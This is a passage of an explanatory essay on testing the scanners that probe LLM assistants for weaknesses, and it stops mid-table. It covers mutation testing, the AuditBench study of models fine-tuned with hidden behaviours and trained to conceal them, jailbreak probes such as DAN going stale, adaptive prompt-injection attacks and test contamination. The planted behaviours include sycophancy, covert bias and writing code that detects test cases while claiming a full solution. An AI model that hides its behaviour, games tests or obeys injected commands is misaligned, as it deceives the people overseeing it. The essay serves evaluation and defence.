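This kind of mutation can make a scanner better at breaking a target. But if none of the rewritten probes succeeds, the clean result is as ambiguous as any other. Mutation testing removes that ambiguity by keeping the probes fixed and making the target worse in a known way.

### Breaking the shop's assistant on purpose

To run a mutation test on a scanner, the shop needs copies of its assistant that each differ from the original in one respect. It can make them in four ways.

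The easiest way to plant a flaw is to weaken the system prompt. Suppose it contains the sentence "Discuss an order only with the customer who placed it." One mutant omits the sentence, and another adds "where possible" to the end. The shop can also remove a rule from its filter, such as the one that blocks Base64. It can widen a tool's permissions, so that the order tool accepts any order number instead of only those of the signed-in customer. Or it can fine-tune a behaviour into the model by training a copy on examples until it offers, say, a discount to anyone who claims to work for the shop.

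Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a service that trains a copy, and it takes longer than editing a prompt. Researchers who mutate smaller neural networks face a similar trade-off between altering a trained network and altering its training. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding that altering the trained network is about 150 times faster.

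Some alterations have no effect. If the model itself refuses malicious requests in Base64, removing the filter rule leaves the assistant as safe as before, and the mutant is equivalent. To show that a mutant is not equivalent, someone has to find a prompt that makes it fail much more often than the original. This has to happen before the scan and without using the scanner. If the shop instead dismisses every mutant that the scanner misses as "probably equivalent", the scanner will always score 100 percent.

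Mutants can also be too easy to detect. If the shop deletes the whole system prompt and switches off the filter, almost any probe will succeed. *muPRL* (2024), which applies mutation testing to agents trained by trial and error, leaves out mutants that are probably equivalent to the original. It also leaves out trivial mutants, because they raise the score without separating good tests from bad ones.

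Alterations of this kind cannot represent a protection that the shop never thought of. If nobody wrote a rule against inventing discounts, there is no rule to delete. Google found the same limit with mistakes in the specification. The shop can still fine-tune a copy to hand out discounts freely, but only after someone has realised that this could go wrong.

### When a mutant counts as detected

A test of ordinary software usually gives the same result every time, but an assistant's answers vary, so a failure on a mutant doesn't prove that the change caused it.

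*New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) lists the definitions researchers have used for when tests detect a mutant of a neural network. The simplest requires at least one input that the original gets right and the mutant gets wrong. This is useless for a chatbot whose answers vary between runs. Suppose an assistant fails each of 500 probes 1 percent of the time. In two scans of the same assistant, the chance that some probe passes the first time and fails the second is over 99 percent, so the definition would almost always count the unchanged assistant as a mutant.

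A better rule requires the mutant to fail significantly more often than the original. Suppose the scanner's judge counts 5 failures in 500 probes for the original. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions, gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one arising by luck if the two copies were equally safe. If the mutant fails 12 of 500 probes, that probability is about 7 percent, and if it fails 13, just under 5 percent. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the mutant therefore needs at least 13 failures to count as detected.

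This comparison also accounts for some of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags harmless refusals will do so on both copies, so the false alarms will roughly cancel out. If the judge misses the failures that the flaw causes, the mutant counts as undetected, which is correct because the scanner's report would have missed the flaw too. The mutation score therefore measures the probes and the judge together.

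However, counting all failures together can hide a flaw. Suppose 10 of the 500 probes try to get another customer's order, and the original resists all 10 while the mutant fails 8. Both copies also fail 5 of the other probes, so the totals are 5 and 13, and the scanner barely detects the mutant. Now the vendor adds 1,500 probes about weapons and malware, which both copies fail 1 percent of the time. The totals become about 20 and 28, a difference that would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time. The larger suite includes all 500 earlier probes but no longer detects the flaw. *New Formulation* sets out to ensure "monotonicity", which means that adding tests never makes a detected mutant undetected.

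The shop can avoid the problem by comparing results for each group of probes. For the 10 order probes, a result of 8 failures against none has a probability of about 0.04 percent. But with more comparisons, at least one difference is more likely to appear significant by chance. *UAMTERS* (2026), a study of robots that use image recognition, counts a mutant as detected if repeated runs differ significantly on at least one image. With 500 probes and a 5 percent threshold for each, that rule could produce up to 25 false detections per mutant on average. The shop should choose its groups in advance and divide the threshold by the number of groups. With 20 groups, the threshold would be 0.25 percent, and the order probe result would still be well below it.

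Statistical significance does not measure the size of a difference, so some researchers also require a minimum effect size. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that mutation testing should estimate how likely the tests are to detect a mutant, rather than whether they do. In one of its experiments, the usual procedure labeled healthy networks as mutants in 6 percent of cases. If the shop scans each mutant ten times, it can report that the scanner detected one mutant in all ten scans and another in three. These detection rates matter to an operator who will run the scanner only once before launch.

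### Forty altered assistants

Suppose the shop makes 40 mutants. Before the scan, its staff look for prompts that expose each flaw, and conclude that 4 of the mutants are equivalent. The scanner detects 27 of the other 36, so its mutation score is 27 / 36, or 75 percent. If the shop had included the equivalent mutants, the score would have been 68 percent.

| Alteration | Mutants | Equivalent | Detected | Score |
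|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened system prompt | 12 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Removed filter rule | 12 | 3 | 9 | 100% |
| Widened tool permission | 8 | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Fine-tuned behaviour | 8 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| All | 40 | 4 | 27 | 75% |

The scanner misses three quarters of the flaws that would let a customer read someone else's order, which are the worst flaws for this shop, even though its overall score looks respectable. A clean scan would be decent evidence that the filter is in place but very poor evidence that the permissions are right.

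The total also depends on the mix of mutants, which the shop chose. With 24 widened permissions and 4 of each other kind, the same detection rates would give an overall score of about 46 percent. The sample is also small, so even if the 36 mutants were a random draw from some larger set of flaws, the margin of error would run from 59 to 86 percent for the total and from 7 to 59 percent for the permissions. With a 5 percent threshold, a scanner that cannot find any of these flaws could still get up to about two detections by chance.

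An auditor can lower a tool's score by choosing flaws the tool will miss. Kiele and colleagues asked language models to plant bugs in small Python programs whose existing tests were fairly weak. When the models could read the tests, 88 percent of their mutants on one benchmark and 79 percent on another passed those tests but failed a much larger set, which showed that they were real bugs. When the models couldn't read the tests, the figures were 12 and 23 percent. An auditor who has read garak's probes could likewise write flaws that garak will miss. A score based on those flaws would be unfair, but they would help the auditor find what to add to garak.

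*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this contest to improve tests. One language model writes mutants that the current tests miss, and another writes tests to catch them. The resulting tests detected 8.6 percent more real faults than those of the best earlier method based on language models. A toolmaker could train a scanner the same way, but would then need new mutants to grade it, because a high score on the old ones would only show that the training had worked.

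Nobody appears to have published a mutation score for garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, Giskard or any other named language model scanner. Their makers could easily use the method, particularly on system prompts and filter rules, where testing a mutant takes little more than an edit and another scan. The closest thing to such a score comes from research on a different kind of tool.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in language models and measured how often an automated investigator could identify them. The investigator's task is harder than a scanner's because it is not told what kind of misconduct to look for and has to describe the behaviour instead of counting bad responses.

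The team, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, started with Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours. One model always flatters the user. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. A fourth, when it can't solve a programming problem, writes code that detects the test cases and presents it as a full solution.

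The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models readily disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used answers that did, as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

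To check that the planting had worked, the team gave each model 50 situations designed to bring out its intended behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, which rules out equivalent mutants, the mutation-testing term for altered versions that behave the same as the original.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that later ones have overtaken. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The team ran each of 13 configurations 16 times per model, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

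| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

The three best tools all get the target to write something other than a normal reply. Prefilling forces it to start its answer with given words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion gives it raw text to continue. In each tool, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned the results in bulk. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques each succeeded about 35 percent of the time, no better than chat alone.

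User sampling, for example, helped the investigator discover the model that was kind only to Anthropic's researchers, which it rarely did with chat alone. The tool made the model write users' messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator was then prompted to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

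The success rates are generous because an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. They resemble a judge's true positive rate reported without its false positive rate, and an investigator that always guessed flattery and self-promotion would sometimes be right. The team also developed its tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviours that also appear in the results, so the results may overstate how well the tools work.

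### Petri and the tools that did not help

Petri is an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. It takes a short written instruction, called a seed, and turns it into a long conversation with the target, then scores the transcript for worrying and bizarre behaviour. Of the tools in AuditBench, it is the most similar to the scanners that companies use. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the first version of Petri with 106 of its standard seeds on each model. They gave the investigator the 50 highest-scoring transcripts, with summaries.

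With this extra evidence, the investigator did slightly worse overall, but the effect varied widely between behaviours. It detected one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries and in 17 of 64 without them. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded 37 times with the summaries, down from 60 without them.

This is partly because the standard seeds mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and partly because of how the investigator behaved. When it had read the summaries, it sent the target only about a third as many prompts of its own, and in half of those runs it used those prompts to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviour. Petri did get one model to show its planted behaviour, which was to grow more cheerful during a conversation, and the summaries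 described this, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

The 30.9 percent therefore measures the combination of Petri with default seeds, a selection of transcripts, and a particular reader, and is not Petri's mutation score. The result could be quite different with seeds about customer service or programming.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the broader pattern a tool-to-agent gap, in which tools that produce useful evidence on their own often don't help an investigator reach the right conclusion. Sometimes the investigator doesn't use a tool, as with plain text completion, which it never tried in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool made models confess to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. In other cases, the evidence was good but the investigator could not turn it into a hypothesis. For example, a tool that reads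 a model's internal activity found signs of "competitive programming" formats in the model that cheats on test cases, and the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles.

The person who reads a scanner's report usually has little time. If the shop's scanner detects a leaked address but lists it among 300 trivial failures, the shop may still launch with the flaw. A mutation test could check for this by giving staff reports on altered and unaltered assistants, without telling them which is which, and asking them whether to launch.

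Earlier exercises used human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and that three teams found it. In another exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues found that investigators who could only exchange messages with the models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Such exercises are hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by having automated agents investigate the model from the first exercise, and AuditBench extends their approach to many models.

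### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

These results all concern artificial flaws. A model trained for an afternoon to flatter people may be much easier to catch than one that became manipulative over months of ordinary training. If so, a tool could score well on planted flaws and still miss natural ones.

AuditBench gives this objection considerable support. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had no KTO training. It succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had KTO training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A benchmark with only the easiest group would have given a success rate more than twice as high as one with only the hardest.

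The ranking of the tools also changed. Automated text completion succeeded 87 and 83 percent of the time on the two groups trained on documents, which implies about 31 percent on those trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to reproduce them when given a document to continue, so the tool's success partly reflected how the researchers had planted the flaw. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

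Sheshadri and colleagues accept that the flaws in their models may be too easy to find. They cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training might be more spread out. But artificial flaws can also be too hard to find. Andrews (2005) found that, in several programs, automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A mutation score is therefore not a safe upper or lower limit on a tool's performance.

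Developers of fuzzers have had the same argument. LAVA, which Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016, automatically adds memory errors to C programs. It finds bytes of the input that the program barely uses, and makes the program misbehave when they equal a particular number. A fuzzer that tries random values has about one chance in four billion of hitting a given four-byte number. Later fuzzers copied such numbers from the program's own comparisons into the input, and found almost all of the bugs in LAVA's best-known test set. This technique is useful, but finding real bugs often requires something else. In 2021, Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs also contained 50 known natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

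In 2020, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer introduced Magma, a benchmark that uses real bugs instead. They took flaws that developers had already fixed and put them back into newer versions of the same programs. They also added code that records when an input reaches a bug and when it triggers one, whether or not the fuzzer detects it.

The shop could copy both ideas. If an earlier version of its system prompt once let a customer see someone else's address, the shop can use that version as a mutant with a flaw known to occur in practice. It can also add an invented customer with a unique address to its test database and search the log for that address. If the tool misses the flaw, the search will show whether the probes failed to obtain the address or the judge overlooked it in the log.

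The objection also applies more to some kinds of flaw than to others. The competent programmer hypothesis is plausible for system prompts, filter rules and permissions, because people write them and make small mistakes, such as deleting a sentence or granting an overly broad permission. Nobody writes a model's trained behaviour line by line, so there is no comparable reason to think that its natural flaws are small departures from a correct version. Results for altered prompts and permissions should therefore carry over to real deployments better than results for fine-tuned behaviours.

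The objection is also weaker against individual misses than against scores. If the order tool will hand over any customer's order and the scanner reports nothing, the scanner has missed a serious flaw, whether or not the flaw was planted. The shop therefore has a reason to follow Google's practice of showing people each surviving mutant. If it learns that the scanner missed six of the eight widened permissions, it can write probes for them or check the permissions by hand without settling whether 75 percent is the right score.

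Even flaws taken from real incidents are not a fair sample of natural flaws, because they include only the ones someone found. The people who found Magma's flaws often used fuzzers. A scanner that catches every leak the shop knows about may still miss the kind that neither customers nor staff have noticed.

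## Probes that go out of date

A scanner that catches every planted flaw in January may miss real ones in December, because its probes stay the same while attackers, models and the shop's own assistant change. A *stale probe* is one that no longer represents what attackers do or what current systems are exposed to. An old probe isn't necessarily stale. If people still paste a 2023 jailbreak into the shop's chat window, the shop needs to know whether that jailbreak works.

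### Why probes age

The most familiar reason a probe goes out of date is that developers fix the attack it uses. If a model's developer trains it to refuse the DAN role play, garak's DAN probes will correctly find no failures. From then on, they show only that the fix still holds. A new role play with the same purpose may still work on the model.

Attackers also change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. The jailbreaks changed gradually. A detector that retrained itself every week on its own labels missed only 0.3 percent overall, which would hardly be possible if each week's jailbreaks were entirely new.

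A scanner probably faces faster drift than this today. The data cover only single messages written by people and end in 2023, and Piet and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector. Attackers adjust when they face a live defence. According to Damianakis and Psounis, they fake the source of a text, disguise it or apply social pressure far more often than the attacks in curated collections do.

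A probe can also go stale when the target gains new features. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a memory and a tool for issuing refunds. The old probes still only test how the assistant answers a typed request, so their results are still correct but cover a smaller part of the system. None of them tests whether an attacker can plant a false note in the memory or trigger a refund. A change of context can matter even without new tools. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) keeps the model and the jailbreak fixed while varying the context, for example by giving the model a persona, and concludes that a success rate measured in the plain state can give an incomplete picture.

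Finally, the judge may rely on wording that new models no longer use. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives "I think it's illegal to do so" as an example of a refusal that the usual phrase lists count as a successful attack. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) extends an older list with phrases such as "I am not allowed to", which is common in Qwen models' output.

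An outdated list of refusal phrases can make a safer model look worse. Suppose last year's assistant complied with 4 of 100 probes and refused the other 96 in phrases on the list, so the scanner reported a success rate of 4 percent. This year's assistant complies with only 2, but it words 30 of its refusals in a new way, so the scanner counts them as successes too and reports 32 percent.

Outdated phrase lists also cause misses. If a new model tends to apologise before giving partial help, the list will count the response as a refusal. Model judges have a similar weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine safety classifiers and found that inserting a common refusal phrase into a harmful response could change the verdict to harmless. garak now includes a refusal classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples, which is less brittle than a phrase list. However, the classifier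 still needs checking against each new model, because its examples reflect how models refused at the time they were written.

### Telling an aged suite from a better system

If a scan's success rate falls from 40 percent on last year's model to 4 percent on this year's, the new model may be safer or the probes may be out of date. To find out which, testers can write new probes of the same kind, with the same goals and number of tries, and run both sets on both models.

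| Case | Probes | Last year's model | This year's model | Share of success remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suite has aged | Old | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| | New | 42% | 35% | 83% |
| The system has improved | Old | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| | New | 42% | 5% | 12% |

The success rate of old probes can fall because the suite has aged or because the model has become better at resisting attacks of this kind. Someone who runs only the old probes can't tell which has happened, but comparing them with new probes can help. If most of the fall is specific to the old probes, the suite has aged, whereas if the new probes lose almost as much of their success, the model has become more resistant.

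The makers of garak warn that comparing scores from different probes is not meaningful, which is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 40 and 42 percent. This test compares how much each set's success rate changes, which is safer, although it still helps if both sets start at a similar level. If the old probes had succeeded 10 percent of the time on last year's model and the new ones 42 percent, the old ones might have been weak from the start.

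The margin of error depends on the size of each set. With 200 independent probes in each, the old set's drop is 36 points, give or take about 7. The new set's drop is 7 points, give or take about 10, so it could be due to chance. The shop can be confident that its old probes have gone out of date, but not that its assistant has improved at all.

The comparison would be much noisier with only one response per probe. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports judge scores for ten responses to each prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest possible. With one response from each model, many of these prompts would appear fixed, or newly dangerous, by chance.

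How people choose the probes can bias the result. A suite often consists of prompts that worked on an earlier model. On any other model, some of them will fail, even if that model is no safer. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this with 150 small models built from 25 collections of training data. For each collection, they took three models trained from scratch with different random seeds, then safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders.

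They then took the 10 percent of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked almost exactly as often on a model that differed only in the order of its safety training, and about 7 percent less often on a model trained from scratch again on the same data. The best attack template stayed the best in 67 percent of model pairs when only the order of safety training differed, and in 27 percent when the whole training run differed.

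These models had at most a billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for commercial ones. The judge also counted too many responses as compliance, though human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern. If the 7 percent carried over, it would lower a success rate of 42 percent to 39. That could explain about three of the seven points that the new probes lost, but it is far too small to explain a fall from 40 percent to 4.

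Trying many new probes on this year's model and keeping the ones that work creates the opposite bias. Those probes will have a high success rate on that model because they were selected for it, and the old suite will look more outdated than it is. Whoever writes the new probes should therefore not test them on either model first.

The shop needs a different check when its assistant gains new tools. A probe that tries to trigger a refund would have scored zero on last year's assistant, which couldn't issue refunds, so the shop learns nothing by comparing that score with this year's. It has to list what the assistant can now read and do, and see which items no probe tests.

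Testing more than two versions also helps. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examines how far the security of model-written code lags behind its functionality. For the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, comparing only the first and newest versions would show that the gap narrowed, but not that it widened in between. A team that used the version in between would have been exposed to the regression.

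Published studies often test only old attacks, with no new ones for comparison. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell on newer models. The paper suggests that safety training has improved. That may be true, but success rates would also fall if developers had only learned to block those methods, and the study included no newly devised ones for comparison. Some small models also resisted attacks because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions, which doesn't show better safety training.

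### Fixed lists against attackers who adapt

Even a new list of prompts has a limitation similar to being out of date, because the tool sends the same prompts however the target responds. A determined attacker studies each refusal and tries something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attack programs to each defence, and the programs learned from each failed attempt. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

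The clearest comparisons come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides commands in an agent's data. Against two defences that rely on prompting, the benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a third defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. The team checked every successful attack by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge do not explain the difference.

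These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often the shop's customers would succeed in attacking such a system. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets, chose the method they thought most likely to break each defence and, for filters, let the attacker see the filter's confidence score. Knowing how a defence worked sometimes helped a lot. One defence, MELON, failed 76 percent of the time against an attacker without that knowledge and 95 percent against one with it.

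AgentDojo's attacks were older than the adaptive ones and also couldn't respond to the defence, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. Adding a newly written fixed list to the comparison would separate them. If that list also scored 1 percent, the problem would lie with fixed lists in general, and rewriting the list every month would not help much.

Adaptive programs also miss attacks that work. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so this compares one program with a crowd, but it shows that the program's failures were not proof of security. In a 2026 result that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the attacker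 was restricted to one particular technique, it broke the model in 64 percent, so it had not made full use of that technique when it could choose freely.

### How toolmakers add and retire probes

garak's maintainers mostly retire probes by switching them off. A default scan runs only the active ones, but NVIDIA keeps the inactive ones in the program's list, where a user can still select them. garak also sorts probes into tiers by importance. Tier 1 is for results that should worry the operator, while the lowest tier, numbered 9, contains probes that are "duplicated, deprecated, fluctuating, or non-adversarial" and that users can usually ignore. In NVIDIA's *probe reference*, for example, a probe that asks the model to output an antivirus test code is in Tier 9 and off by default.

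A user can't tell from the tier alone whether a probe is out of date, since a duplicate of a current probe would also be in Tier 9. A probe with fluctuating results may be a nuisance in a benchmark but still expose a weakness that a persistent attacker could use.

Anyone can add new attacks to garak by writing small Python modules, and outsiders also distribute their own. 0DIN's *Probes* offers downloadable garak packs of jailbreaks that 0DIN has disclosed. Each pack has a version number, which is useful because two scans reported only as "garak" may have used quite different probes.

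Promptfoo relies more on attacks written for the application being tested. Webster explains in *Promptfoo vs Garak* that the tool reads the application's system prompt and purpose and has a model write suitable attacks. An attack on a human resources chatbot, for example, might ask for the salaries of everyone in engineering. Webster co-founded Promptfoo, and the comparison undersells garak by describing it as focused on single-turn responses. garak's GPT-2 attacker already held multi-turn conversations in 2024, and NVIDIA now also lists a probe for agents.

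A tool that writes its attacks during the scan has fewer prompts to retire, but it can still go out of date. PyRIT's adaptive attacks, like Promptfoo's, depend on the attacker model and its instructions. If those instructions describe only the tricks of 2024, the tool will produce new wordings of old attacks. Promptfoo's database of published vulnerabilities at least makes it easy to notice when a finding is old. Its entry *LLM False Refusal Bias* names the seven models in the original study, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so a reader can see that the entry doesn't show the problem in current models. Every probe in a suite could likewise list the models it was tested on and the date it last worked.

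### Why keep the old ones

Old probes are good at catching regressions, which are flaws that appear or return when someone changes a system that used to work. They take few resources to run, and when one succeeds, the result is easy to interpret because the system resisted the same prompt before.

Safety work can cause regressions. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case at Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey commands in text a user had pasted. If the maintainers of a test suite had dropped its pasted-text probes as outdated, they would have missed this regression.

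Old attacks can also become more effective as models improve. In an early example from NVIDIA, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded commands than an older GPT-3 model. A model has to decode a message before it can follow the command inside, so a probe that fails against a weak model may work on its successor. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that models from different training runs broke on noticeably different prompts, which also suggests that failed probes are worth retrying on new models. If their findings apply to larger models, the shop should run its whole archive whenever its supplier moves to a newly trained base model, and could run a smaller selection after an update to the safety training alone.

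A regression test needs to run each probe several times. If an old jailbreak starts working again one time in ten, a test with five independent tries will miss it 59 percent of the time.

The other reason to keep old probes is to compare results over time. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends giving each test a version number that changes whenever an update could affect the scores, such as a new time limit or different data. If two models took different versions, the tester can run the older model on the new version or the newer model on the old one. The tester can rerun the older model only while it is still available, which is a good reason to test new probes on the current model before replacing that model.

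Relative scores can shift even if the probes stay the same. According to garak's *Calibration*, the tool compares a target with a group of recent models by subtracting the group's average pass rate from the target's and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's results vary. Suppose the shop's assistant passes 90 percent of the time, while the group averages 65 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. The score is 25/20, or +1.25, which garak labels much better than average. If NVIDIA replaces the group a year later with newer models that average 96 percent with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same pass rate scores −6/4, or −1.5, which is labeled much worse than average. The shop should therefore record the raw pass rate as well as the relative score.

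Old probes do harm when they dilute a total, as the 1,500 extra probes did when they hid a planted flaw in the mutation-testing example. Keeping them is fine if the report gives separate rates for old and new probes.

### What live generation costs

Attacks written during the scan stay closer to what a current attacker would try, but they are harder to reproduce. Suppose Promptfoo breaks the shop's assistant in 10 percent of scenarios in March and 25 percent in June. The assistant may have become worse or the attacker model better. To separate these explanations, the shop has to rerun the March attacker in June with the same instructions and number of attempts, but a commercial attacker model may no longer be available.

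The result also depends on whether the attacker model refuses to write attacks. Most commercial models have had safety training, and one that refuses to write a convincing request for customer data may send a polite question instead, or nothing. The scan then reports no vulnerabilities. A tool should count and report these refusals, as it should report a target that did not answer.

Programs that learn from their successes can also become repetitive. Damianakis and Psounis cite OpenAI's GPT-Red, an automated attacker that settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Such a program would keep producing new text while testing less and less.

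Saving each successful attack as a fixed probe recovers some of the lost reproducibility. This works well for single messages, but in a longer conversation each of the attacker's messages responds to what the target has written. If a new version of the assistant answers the first message differently, the saved second message may make no sense, and the probe may fail for that reason alone. The shop can replay the saved conversation to check for an exact regression, but it needs an attacker that starts again from the first message and adapts to find out whether the weakness is still there.

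## Test material in training data, and models that recognise tests

Even a recent probe can give a misleading result because of *contamination*, which occurs when the target, a filter or the judge has been exposed to the test material, or to close copies of it, before the test.

Leaked answers invalidate a chemistry exam because a student can memorise them without knowing any chemistry. Training a model on known attacks, by contrast, is a legitimate defence, since a model that has learned to refuse the DAN role play is protected against customers who paste it. But the resulting safety score is not evidence about attacks the model has never encountered. More generally, *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts earlier access to test material as contamination only if it lets a system reach its score without the ability the score is supposed to measure.

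Suppose 80 of the shop's 100 probes were in the model's training data. The assistant resists all 80 but fails 10 of the other 20, so the reported attack success rate is 10 percent. The shop needs to see the separate rates, which are zero for the known attacks and 50 percent for the new ones.

To address this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. The card also reports that resistance to prompt injection, in which commands are hidden in outside content, rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. However, those attacks came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model. The result is therefore good evidence of resistance to GPT-Red but weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who work differently.

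A filter that has learned the public jailbreaks can hide weaknesses in the model behind it. If the shop's filter has learned them, it blocks them before they reach the model, so a clean scan doesn't show how the model would respond to an attack that gets through. The shop can find out more by running the scan again with the filter off.

When a judge has seen the test material, the test can overstate how many failures it catches. Suppose an auditor checks a judge on labelled responses that its developer also used for training. The judge catches 95 percent of the failures in those responses, but only 60 percent in new ones. If the shop's assistant fails 50 times, the auditor will expect the judge to catch about 48 of the failures, but it will catch 30. None of the studies below measured this effect, so an auditor's best protection is to label new responses from the target.

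### Looking for exposure

The most direct check is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search misses reworded or translated prompts. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The reworded questions got past filters that look for matching text, and training on them raised the small model's performance to the level of GPT-4.

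A similarity score can catch some rewordings, but someone has to choose the cutoff. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the 520 prompts in AdvBench with one another. About 11 percent of the prompts had a near-copy in the set at a cutoff of 0.99, over 45 percent at 0.95, and about 89 percent at 0.85. Only about 6 percent of an equally large sample of school maths problems had a near-copy at 0.85.

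These copies make it easy to contaminate a test by accident. If a developer trains a model on a random half of AdvBench and tests it on the other half, on average more than a fifth of the test prompts will have a near-copy in the training half, even at the 0.95 cutoff. Test makers also reuse each other's prompts. *JailbreakBench* (2024) contains 100 harmful requests, of which 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. A developer could keep JailbreakBench out of the training data and still expose the model to part of it through those sources.

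Testers can avoid using material that is already in the training data by choosing only material that appeared after training ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of dangerous abilities like this one, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but in a test of refusals it makes the model look safer.

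This method depends on knowing when training ended, and outsiders usually have only the developer's word for that.

Some test makers add a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can search for the marker and leave those files out of the training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. Both methods fail if someone copies the prompts without the marker. A developer may also have a good reason to keep attack prompts, since they help the model learn to refuse.

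Asking a model to complete a test prompt is also inconclusive. A model trained to refuse the prompt may decline to continue it even if it has seen the text many times. Angulo and colleagues point out that this method cannot rule out exposure when outsiders have no access to the training data.

### What a private test set does not prevent

A private test set prevents verbatim copying as long as it stays private. Running it on a commercial model sends the prompts to that model's developer, which is one reason it matters who holds the set. Angulo and colleagues argue that secrecy stops only one of five kinds of contamination. They order the kinds so that the main safeguard against each one does not stop the next. The table applies their scheme to safety tests.

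| Kind | What the system has access to | Example | Safeguard that fails | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
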